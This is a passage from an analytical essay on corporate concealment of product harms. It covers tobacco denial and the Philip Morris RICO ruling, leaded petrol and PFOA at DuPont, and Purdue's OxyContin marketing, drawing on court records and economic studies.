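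Kessler found that the companies recognised internally, before 1964, the growing evidence linking smoking to cancer. She also found that they began a joint campaign to deny the link in the 1950s, even though their own documents acknowledged it. Surgeon General Leroy Burney called heavy smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957, and by 1959 he described smoking as "a principal factor" in the disease's rise, according to *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*. The industry did not publicly accept that smoking causes cancer until 1999.

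The companies closely studied how nicotine acts on the body and how a cigarette's design changes the dose. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary of the trial evidence, they acknowledged internally that nicotine is addictive and engineered cigarettes to keep smokers addicted, while denying both in public for decades. The most famous denial came on April 14, 1994, when the chief executives of seven American companies told a congressional committee under oath that nicotine was not addictive. The head of Philip Morris also testified that the company did not manipulate nicotine levels.

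Second-hand smoke posed a different threat to the companies because non-smokers had not chosen the risk. Research in the early 1970s began to suggest that other people's smoke was harmful. Smoke Free Partnership's *Lifting the smokescreen* reports that the industry privately considered this "secondary issue" even more dangerous to its interests than the harm to smokers. Internal papers described the industry's own research on second-hand smoke as sensitive. The companies had no "objective science" to support their position, and their own studies might undermine it.

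That worry is a rare written record of the reasoning behind strategic ignorance. The companies still pursued research, and they set up a jointly funded Center for Indoor Air Research, which made their studies appear independent. The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation quotes Kessler's 2006 conclusion that the companies "continue to obscure the fact" that second-hand smoke is hazardous.

Perhaps the most damaging comparison concerns low-tar cigarettes. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, the companies knew that people who switched to them took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so got more tar than advertised. For some time the companies understood this better than regulators did. They still sold the brands as "health reassurance". In a passage that the American Lung Association quotes, Kessler found that the companies knew smokers were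 using these claims as an excuse not to quit.

### How the documents came out

Whistleblowers leaked some internal industry documents, and researchers published the first study based on such documents in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Lawsuits by American states produced far more. In Minnesota's case, the court ordered the companies to put the documents they had handed over in discovery into a depository. In November 1998, the companies reached the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, agreeing to pay them, restrict marketing and open company files to the public. The University of California, San Francisco now runs a searchable archive of the documents, the Truth Tobacco Industry Documents.

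The archive is enormous but incomplete, because companies can still withhold papers covered by legal privilege. Kessler did make them publish a list of what they were withholding and why. The privilege exemption matters because lawyers were so closely involved in the scheme. CNNMoney (2006) quotes Kessler's finding that they "played an absolutely central role" in creating it and carrying it out.

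Other company documents no longer exist. In 2004, the court found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated its order to preserve evidence. It barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each person, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. Destroying evidence can make a company's surviving files less incriminating than the full set.

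### United States v. Philip Morris

In 1999, the Justice Department sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law best known for its use against the Mafia. It was a civil case, so nobody faced prison. The government had to prove that the defendants belonged to an "enterprise", which can be an informal alliance, and that they ran its affairs through a pattern of racketeering. The racketeering here was mail and wire fraud, both of which require a scheme to deceive and an intent to defraud. To win an injunction, the government also had to show that the companies were reasonably likely to break the law again.

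Kessler heard the case without a jury. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006, in an opinion of nearly 1,700 pages, she found that the defendants had:

- falsely denied that smoking causes disease;
- falsely denied that smoking and nicotine are addictive;
- falsely denied manipulating cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine for addiction;
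- falsely presented light and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful;
- falsely denied marketing to young people;
- falsely denied that second-hand smoke causes disease;
- suppressed documents and research to mislead the public and limit their liability.

The government failed to prove one important allegation, that the companies deliberately chose not to sell feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

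The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* required the companies to stop making misleading statements about cigarettes and stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". They also had to publish corrections and keep their internal documents online. Judge Kessler imposed none of this on the manufacturer Liggett, which had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and had helped prosecutors pursue the other companies.

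### Why the government recovered no money

In 2000 Kessler dismissed the government's claims for its past medical costs. The government then asked for $289 billion of the companies' past profits, a remedy called disgorgement. In 2005 the appeals court ruled it out by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Sentelle. FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* explains that civil remedies under RICO have to be "forward looking". A court can use them to prevent future fraud, but not to take back profits from past fraud.

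The Justice Department also wanted the companies to pay for a programme to help people stop smoking, but near the end of the trial it cut its request from $130 billion to $14 billion. Anti-smoking advocates and Democrats in Congress claimed that political appointees had imposed the cut, according to CSP Daily News' *Cigarette Makers Lose Lawsuit*. Kessler felt bound by the appeals court's ruling and refused to order even the smaller amount.

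CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that a financial analyst called the result a complete win for the companies "from a business perspective". The companies still had to pay the states under the 1998 settlement. But in the previous section's model, a purely forward-looking penalty is a very weak deterrent, because a firm that profits from concealment for fifty years keeps all of those profits when it is caught.

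### The corrective statements

The companies had to publish corrections on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, low-tar cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and second-hand smoke. The original order required television advertisements by February 2007. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and upheld most of it in 2009.

The two sides then fought over the wording. In 2012 Kessler approved an introduction saying that a federal court had ruled that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public". The D.C. Circuit rejected the introduction because it revealed nothing about cigarettes and so went beyond preventing future fraud. The first advertisements appeared in November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*), 11 years after Kessler's original ruling.

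Signs in shops took even longer. In December 2022 the court ordered the companies to display the statements in more than 200,000 stores for 21 months, starting in July 2023. In a later check of 29,000 retailers, about 80% had complied. In 2024, 37% of American adults reported seeing the signs, and just over half of those people trusted them.

### The companies' defence

In the *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the government had not met RICO's requirements for liability or for the remedies it wanted. R.J. Reynolds (2010) told the Supreme Court that the disputed statements were opinions about unsettled science, or were true on at least one reasonable reading. It added that nobody had alleged or found that any individual at the companies had said something they believed to be false. The companies also argued that the 1998 settlement already restrained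 them, so an injunction was unnecessary.

The argument that the science was unsettled has some force for January 1954, when serious people could hold that the harm was "not proven". It gets weaker every year after that, and I think it fails by 1964 at the latest.

 It also does little for the low-tar brands, where the companies knew more than the outside scientists did.

Knowledge in a large company is spread across many people. If the law required one person to hold both the knowledge and the intent, a firm could protect itself by keeping its scientists away from its spokespeople. The appeals court upheld the fraud findings against all the manufacturers that appealed. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the U.S. Department of Justice notes that the court also rejected a separate claim by Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, that it had no intent to defraud.

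The companies' free-speech defence failed too. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009), the appeals court held that judges may order a company to publish truthful information as a remedy for earlier fraud. Philip Morris USA (2010) argued that the appeals judges should have re-examined the facts, as they must in some free-speech cases, instead of asking only whether Judge Kessler had clearly erred. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. That left the judgment standing but did not endorse its reasoning.

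Kessler's findings do not automatically carry over to lawsuits by individual smokers. In *Bifolck v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2020), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut recalled declining to treat six of the issues as already settled against the company.

### Deaths and other industries

We cannot determine from internal documents how many people the campaign killed, because that depends on how many smokers would have quit, or never started, if the companies had told the truth in 1954. Annual cigarette sales in the United States rose from 369 billion to 488 billion between 1954 and 1961, and consumption per person rose by about 20%. We would expect increases like these if the Frank Statement and its successors worked, but sales might have recovered from the scare anyway, and the archive contains no similar country without a campaign to compare against. Kessler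 did not need to settle the question, since a scheme to defraud is illegal whether or not it succeeds.

The tobacco files also can't show how common this behaviour is, because few other industries have had to open their records on a similar scale. Some evidence suggests that tobacco was not the first. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt's *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (2015) describes how sugar companies set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported their position. In 1954 the new tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director. Hockett already knew the sugar industry's methods, though his hiring doesn't prove that the tobacco companies copied them.

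## Historical records: leaded petrol and PFOA

The makers of leaded petrol had less outside research to dispute than the tobacco companies did, because for about forty years they paid for most of the research themselves.

### Why General Motors chose lead

Early car engines "knocked" when fuel burned unevenly under high pressure, which limited how powerful manufacturers could make them. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon of petrol stopped the knock. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) shows that the researchers already knew of other remedies, including benzol (a form of benzene) and ethyl alcohol, which worked as well as lead when it made up 10 to 20% of the fuel.

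Treating a gallon of petrol took only a penny's worth of lead. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated that a fifth of the petrol market at 3 cents a gallon would bring in about $36 million a year. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents, to sell the additive. Benzol and alcohol blends probably offered much less profit because other companies were already selling them.

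In April 1925 Midgley told chemists that, as far as science knew, lead was the only material available to reduce engine knock. Three years earlier, his own paper had described alcohol and benzene as known ways to do so. A few months after the speech, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately that benzol blends were "equal or superior" to leaded petrol. The companies could have argued that alcohol would be hard to supply on the scale the country needed, but instead they said that no alternative existed, which their own papers contradict.

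### The deaths of 1924

In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and convulse. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that five of the 49 men there died and 35 became severely ill. Other workers had already died at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Rosner and Markowitz's figures add up to at least 11 deaths at the three sites, and Kovarik's to at least 19.

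Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters. About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

The workers had handled the concentrated chemical, so their deaths didn't show whether diluted lead in exhaust fumes would harm the public. The US Bureau of Mines ran the main study of that question, and General Motors paid for it. The first contract, in 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 General Motors gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl gained the right to approve them. The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the Bureau released findings that cleared leaded petrol. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, objected that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages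 where lead dust could not build up.

### Kehoe's rule

New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales. That month the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

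Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised Ethyl, said the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard", but that a fuel this valuable should not be thrown away "on the basis of opinion". The medical director of a New York hospital proposed the opposite rule, that leaded petrol should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it wasn't poisonous. Kehoe's rule prevailed, and Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that it delayed controls on lead in the environment for nearly four decades.

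Kehoe had a reasonable case in 1925. Nobody can prove that a substance is harmless to everyone, so strictly requiring such proof would keep most new chemicals off the market. Motorists had used leaded petrol for 27 months without any obvious outbreak of poisoning. Many people expected oil to run short, and more efficient engines would use less of it. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in the health statistics of large cities to justify a ban.

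But doctors already knew that lead accumulates in the body, and 27 months is a short time to look for harm from a slow poison. A ban would also have harmed the country less than people at the conference were told, because there were other ways to stop engine knock.

A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then studied 252 people in Dayton and Cincinnati, of whom only 134 were drivers or garage workers exposed to leaded petrol. If that exposure had made one person in 200 seriously ill, the committee would have had about an even chance of finding no serious cases among them. The committee relied on an Ethyl test to estimate how much lead would reach the street. In that test, 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik points out that lead would have collected there only early on, and that Ethyl had run the engine for just 1,000 hours.

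In January 1926 the committee, which included Howell and Chesney, found "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. The Public Health Service instead followed Kehoe's advice to let the industry conduct and pay for the research.

This decision did more damage than the rule itself. Suppose a product is harmful, and each year there is a 20% chance that someone proves it. Under Kehoe's rule, the company can expect to keep selling it for about five years. If the company pays for most of the research and chooses the questions, that chance might fall to 2%, and sales would last fifty years on average. This can happen without any scientist lying, as long as nobody does the decisive study. Under the opposite rule, the company earns nothing until the evidence is in,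 so slow research costs it money.

The lead industry built a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati for Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, and paid all but $1 a year of his salary. He boasted that the laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead. Volunteers there ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years, and Kehoe concluded that the body eventually excretes as much as it takes in. He held that lead in the body was natural and did not harm adults below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. That was the level at which a doctor could see symptoms, so the research could easily miss subtler damage.

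### Patterson's measurements

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair kept contaminating the samples. After introducing much stricter controls, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

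According to Caltech, Patterson estimated in September 1965 that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much.

Kehoe had treated typical lead levels as natural. If the people he regarded as normal already carried 100 times the natural amount, their levels were no evidence of safety. But Patterson's measurements did not show that typical levels made people ill, so when he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", he was partly inferring the harm from the exposure.

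Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966, where Patterson said that health agencies were violating their duties by working with the industry to judge whether lead was dangerous. According to Kovarik, Patterson lost his research funding over this stand. Later samples of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed the findings.

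### The phase-out

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973, fifty years after sales began. Bridbord and Hanson, who helped draft the limit, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) how much the agency needed independent scientists and independently funded research. General Motors and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl in 1962, so the original owners had taken their profits before any limit was set.

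In 1985 the EPA ordered a further cut of about 90% in the lead allowed in petrol. The limit fell from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July and again in January 1986. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) reported the agency's forecast that the cut would spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone. By then Americans had burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol.

The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, reports that the lead additive lowered the intelligence and disordered the behaviour of millions of children, and caused millions of adults to die early from heart and kidney disease.

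### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont, which had made tetraethyl lead in the 1920s, later faced a similar choice over the Teflon chemical PFOA. From 1951 its Washington Works plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's decisions from thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits.

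By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew the chemical persisted in nature and built up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two of them had eye and nostril defects. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, but a defect rate of 20% was alarming under DuPont's own guidelines. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit and did not alert the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

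In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains and found PFOA in it. In May, nine heads of business units met to decide whether to stop using the chemical, keep using it and cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled production.

The memo of that meeting gives DuPont's side. Its author recorded a "consensus" that PFOA was not a health hazard "at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales say the memo left out key details, but they accept that no document clearly shows senior managers consciously deciding to harm anyone.

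A decision at DuPont in 1991 is better evidence of strategic ignorance. When company scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Local residents later brought a class action, and under the settlement an independent panel of scientists studied PFOA's effects. In 2012 the panel linked it to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

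### The price of an incinerator

According to the 1984 memo, an incinerator to limit emissions would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put its total cost at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. Giving up PFOA altogether would have put $100–200 million in annual profit at risk, worth about $1.1 billion in total.

They then assume that DuPont foresaw every penalty it would pay up to 2017. The last column of this table shows each payment discounted at their 9.8% rate.

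| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Class action settlement | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | EPA settlement over undisclosed information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 individual claims | $670 million | $31 million |
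| | Total | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. By the deterrence formula in the section on economic theory, shareholders did better if DuPont kept polluting than if it bought an $18.8 million incinerator, unless the chance of having to pay the $100 million was above about 19%.

The public would have gained far more from the incinerator. Shapira and Zingales estimate the social cost of the pollution at $369 million in 1984 dollars, about twenty times the cost of the incinerator. They count only the six diseases among 70,000 people near the plant from 1984 to 2013, leave out environmental damage, and value each life lost at $3.6 million. Even on this low estimate, the incinerator would have been worth building if it had prevented just over 5% of the harm. On the same figures, Teflon's profits exceeded the harm, so the case for fitting an incinerator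 is much stronger than the case for closing the business.

### Why nothing stopped it

Delay weakened the lawsuits more than anything else. The 2017 settlement was the largest payment, but discounted to 1984 it was worth only $31 million. The neighbours could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of, and DuPont worked to keep them from finding out about it. A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down about PFOA, and the recipients of one 1994 memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding. The case began only because a farming family, the Tennants, lost their cattle beside a DuPont landfill.

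Regulators depended on the company for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let firms keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and the firms held most of that evidence. DuPont referred to PFOA by several different names in its reports. After tests found PFOA above the company's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it adopted a new guideline of 150. Other companies behaved similarly. When the EPA offered chemical companies a partial amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. Officials also had reasons to stay friendly with a big local employer. The West Virginia regulator who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

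The decision-makers had little reputational reason to stop. When the press began covering the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired, and journalists did not connect the other ten with PFOA. The local papers relied on DuPont's advertising. One former chief executive's obituary praised him as an environmentalist for ending production of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer, a hazard that DuPont handled very differently from PFOA.

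### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The 19% break-even chance depends heavily on a few assumptions. The cost is $18.8 million only if the incinerator runs forever. If DuPont had switched it off in 2013, the cost would have been about $15 million and the break-even chance about 15%. Shapira and Zingales also leave out any loss of reputation. If DuPont had expected that loss to add another $100 million, the break-even chance would fall to about 9%.

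Changing other assumptions makes pollution look even more profitable. The 9.8% discount rate comes from three-month government debt, but ten-year debt paid 13.5%, and using that rate raises the break-even chance to about 27%. The calculation also assumes that an incinerator would have prevented every later penalty, although the plant had already been polluting for 33 years. If an incinerator had prevented only half of those penalties, the break-even chance would be about 38%.

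DuPont's chance of being caught is harder to estimate. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was below 19%, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. First, Robert Bilott, an experienced corporate defence lawyer, took the Tennants' case. Second, DuPont staff wrote candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. Third, West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let exposed people claim the cost of medical monitoring. Fourth, Bilott's team spent settlement money on a very large health study. If each event had a 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

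This argument is weaker than it looks. Almost any series of real events seems improbable when someone multiplies the probabilities of each one, and DuPont might have been caught another way. The events were also not independent, since Bilott was central to several of them. The health study mainly increased the penalty. The amnesty is better evidence that DuPont had little to fear, because it shows how much chemical companies had been able to keep from the EPA.

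Nobody has found a document in which DuPont's managers estimated their chance of being caught. Shapira and Zingales treat the fact that company insiders called PFOA the "number one legal issue" as a sign that managers in 1984 expected a large penalty. But elsewhere in the paper they date that realisation to the early 1990s. Their calculation shows that the decision could have been profitable, but not that the managers made it for that reason.

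The records on leaded petrol have a different gap, because nobody had properly measured the lead in street air by 1925. The companies had no equivalent of DuPont's tap-water results. Midgley's 1923 estimate does show that General Motors had worked out the profits, and the letters about benzol show that the companies knew of alternatives. The evidence that they misled the public about alternatives is therefore stronger than the evidence that they knew how much harm the exhaust would do.

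## Court records and natural experiments: opioid marketing

It is hard to say how many people were killed by the Frank Statement in the 1950s or the campaign for leaded petrol in the 1920s, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. Economists have a better chance of estimating the deaths caused by marketing the painkiller OxyContin, because they can compare states. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, expected poor sales in five American states and had reason to market it less there. Purdue companies also pleaded guilty twice, in 2007 and 2020, and admitted many of the facts.

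OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of oxycodone, an opioid stronger than morphine. Patients take it every twelve hours, so each tablet holds a large dose. Anyone who crushed the original version could get the whole dose at once. The Sackler family owned Purdue, the drug's maker, and several family members sat on its board.

### What Purdue told doctors

In early 1995, before launching OxyContin, Purdue obtained market research from focus groups of 40 doctors about using the drug for pain not caused by cancer. The researchers reported that the drug's "biggest negative" was "the abuse potential". From December 1995 to June 2001, some Purdue supervisors and employees, with intent to defraud or mislead, countered this objection by falsely marketing OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers.

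These admissions come from the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, signed in 2007 when it pleaded guilty to misbranding in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia. Misbranding means selling a drug with false or misleading labelling. Three executives also pleaded guilty, but they did not agree that they had personally known all of the facts. They could still be convicted because they had the authority to prevent or correct the misbranding.

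OxyContin's label, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stated that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had no clinical studies showing this. Some sales representatives went further, telling doctors that OxyContin caused no "buzz" and could be used to "weed out" addicts. Some also said that the oxycodone was harder to extract for injection, although Purdue had recovered about 68% of it from a crushed tablet in its own study.

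Purdue also did not correct the many doctors who wrongly thought that oxycodone was weaker than morphine, a mistake that was convenient for the company. In 1997, some supervisors and employees said they did not want to do anything to change that view.

The clearest case of suppression concerns withdrawal symptoms. In March 2000 a medical journal published a Purdue study of osteoarthritis patients. The article, which company staff had helped write, suggested that people on low doses could stop abruptly without withdrawal. Two months later, Purdue's medical department reported at least three calls in two days about patients who could not stop without symptoms. The company still sent the article to its whole sales force as a marketing aid.

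In February 2001, a review of the data listed possible withdrawal symptoms in 11 of the 106 patients who had started the study. An employee asked whether to write this up or whether it would "add to the current negative press". A supervisor replied, "I would not write it up at this point". Between the review and the end of June, staff gave sales representatives another 10,615 copies of the original article.

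The symptoms were ambiguous. A British affiliate of Purdue had pointed out in 1999 that restlessness and anxiety might have come from returning pain rather than withdrawal. But it had also advised that over-reporting withdrawal was safer than under-reporting it, and Purdue under-reported it.

By March 2000, staff in different parts of the company had received reports of people abusing OxyContin or selling it illegally in several communities. Some representatives kept making the false claims until at least June 2001.

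### The sales force and its bonuses

In *Prescription Drugs* (2003), GAO, Congress's auditing agency, described how Purdue doubled its sales force between 1996 and 2001 and urged doctors, including primary care doctors, to prescribe OxyContin for moderate to severe pain unrelated to cancer. Annual OxyContin prescriptions rose from about 317,000 to 7.2 million over the same period.

The evidence on bonuses is weaker because it consists of allegations. The head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) told a congressional hearing that Purdue gave representatives incentives to sell large quantities, according to California Healthline's *DEA Head Blames OxyContin Manufacturer for Abuse of Drug*. In an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020), prosecutors alleged that from 2010 to 2013 representatives' pay depended partly on how many OxyContin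 prescriptions their doctors wrote, and that representatives who missed their sales goals faced corrective plans. Purdue denied the attachment's allegations except those it admitted in its guilty plea.

### Five states with triplicate forms

When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs on special triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. In 2001 only 58% of California's doctors had requested the forms, so the rest could not prescribe OxyContin.

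Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, obtained Purdue's launch plan, budgets and focus group research from state investigations and lawsuits. The focus group report said that doctors in triplicate states "were not enthusiastic about the product", and recommended promoting it only in other states. It also said that the few prescriptions these doctors would write probably did not justify a separate marketing effort.

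Alpert and colleagues then compared overdose deaths in the two groups of states. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is

effect = (change in other states) − (change in triplicate states)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as new attitudes to treating pain. The comparison also removes fixed differences between the states. It works only if deaths in the two groups would otherwise have risen at the same rate, which is called the parallel trends assumption.

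Before 1996 the trends were similar, and the triplicate states actually had more overdose deaths per person. Within a few years of the launch, the other states had overtaken them. By 2000 distributors were supplying more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person in the other states. The gap in deaths kept growing:

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in the other states | Increase over the expected rate |
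|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths over the whole period if they had been triplicate states at the launch. That is 4.21 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, or about 8,400 fewer a year among the roughly 200 million people who lived in those states.

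Many of the later deaths involved drugs that Purdue didn't sell. In 2010 the company made OxyContin harder to crush, and some users switched to heroin, which dealers later mixed with fentanyl. Deaths from both drugs then rose faster in the states that had received more OxyContin.

### Checks and objections

The most convincing check uses hydrocodone, another common opioid, which the triplicate rules mostly did not cover. The amount of hydrocodone distributed per person was almost identical in the two groups of states throughout. If people in the other states had wanted more opioids, they should have used more hydrocodone too.

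Four of the five triplicate states are among the largest in the country, so the researchers compared them with the four largest other states, and separately compared big-city counties. The gap remained in both comparisons, as it did when they left out cocaine deaths and when they controlled for later opioid policies. Suicides and deaths from alcohol-related liver disease did not follow the same pattern. Finally, the researchers repeated the analysis with other groups of five states in place of the triplicate states. No other group had such low growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

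The main objection is that the triplicate forms might have saved lives regardless of Purdue's marketing plans. Alpert and colleagues respond by examining Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped their triplicate programmes in 1994. Doctors there still prescribed about as little oxycodone in 1995 as doctors in the triplicate states, but after OxyContin's launch, overdose deaths rose as they did in states that had never had the forms. The five triplicate states had also dropped their programmes by 2004, yet their overdose deaths continued to grow slowly.

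I think this answers only half of the objection. It is good evidence that the forms did not leave behind a lasting culture of caution, though it rests on two states. But in the five triplicate states, the forms were discouraging both doctors and Purdue during the launch. Either effect could have given OxyContin a slow start that lasted. Nobody has state-by-state figures for Purdue's marketing in those years. The earliest figures Alpert and colleagues could use cover 2013 to 2016, when doctors in the other states received 44 to 71% more in OxyContin-related payments per head of population.

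The study is therefore strong evidence that the launch of OxyContin caused many deaths, weaker evidence that marketing was the reason, and even weaker evidence of how many deaths the false claims caused. Alpert and colleagues also estimate that OxyContin explains 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996. That figure is less certain than the comparison between states, because it uses the difference between states to estimate how many people would have died nationwide without the drug.

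One of Purdue's lawyers said in 2018 that doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and third parties who supplied drugs illegally had caused the epidemic, and that Purdue controlled none of them. The company did not control them, but they prescribed or supplied its drug, and the comparison between states includes the resulting deaths.

### Payments to doctors

Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) studied drug companies' payments to individual doctors and prescribing in Medicare's drug programme. Alpert and colleagues cite the study as evidence that this kind of promotion increases prescribing.

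Such studies are weaker evidence of cause because companies choose whom to pay. Purdue aimed its sales visits at the doctors who already prescribed the most opioids, so those doctors would have prescribed more than others even if the visits had no effect. Comparing each doctor before and after a payment helps, but a representative may start buying lunches just as a doctor is becoming interested in the drug. Such studies also measure prescriptions, which are only indirect evidence about deaths. By contrast, Purdue did not choose which states required triplicate forms, since those states had adopted them between 1939 and 1988.

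Purdue's own estimates have the same problem. According to prosecutors, a consulting company told Purdue in 2013 that sales visits raised prescribing by 53% among the highest-volume doctors and by 33% among those in the middle. These figures may be wrong, but they are good evidence of how much Purdue's managers believed the visits increased prescribing.

### Did the 2007 penalty change anything?

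Purdue and the three executives agreed to pay $634.5 million in 2007 (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty*, 2007). Discounted to 2000 at the 7% rate used in the section on economic theory, that was worth about $395 million, just over a third of OxyContin revenue in 2000. A Purdue spokesman objected to any suggestion that the plea was connected with abuse of the drug and said the company had promoted it only to health professionals (*The Philadelphia Inquirer*, 2007).

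| | Amount |
|---|---|
| OxyContin revenue, January 1996 to June 2001 | $2.8 billion |
| Penalties agreed in 2007 | $0.63 billion |
| OxyContin revenue in 2010 alone | $3.1 billion |
| Company payments to the Sacklers, 2008–2018 | $10.7 billion |
| Federal fine, forfeiture and civil claim agreed in 2020 | $8.3 billion |
| Amount the federal government agreed to collect | $0.225 billion |

In 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three conspiracies. It admitted that the first ran from May 2007, the month of its earlier plea, to March 2017. Purdue had an internal programme to spot doctors whose patients might be misusing or reselling its drugs, and it told sales representatives to stop visiting some of them. But when it reported its sales to the DEA, which limits how much of these drugs companies can make, it did not disclose that those doctors had written more than 1.4 million OxyContin prescriptions.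 For more than 100 doctors and other prescribers, it neither gave the DEA full information nor stopped sales visits when it should have.

The company also admitted paying two prescribers partly to get them to write more prescriptions. It paid $959,700 to Practice Fusion, a medical records company, for services that included on-screen alerts to doctors about treating pain. The alerts were intended partly to increase opioid sales.

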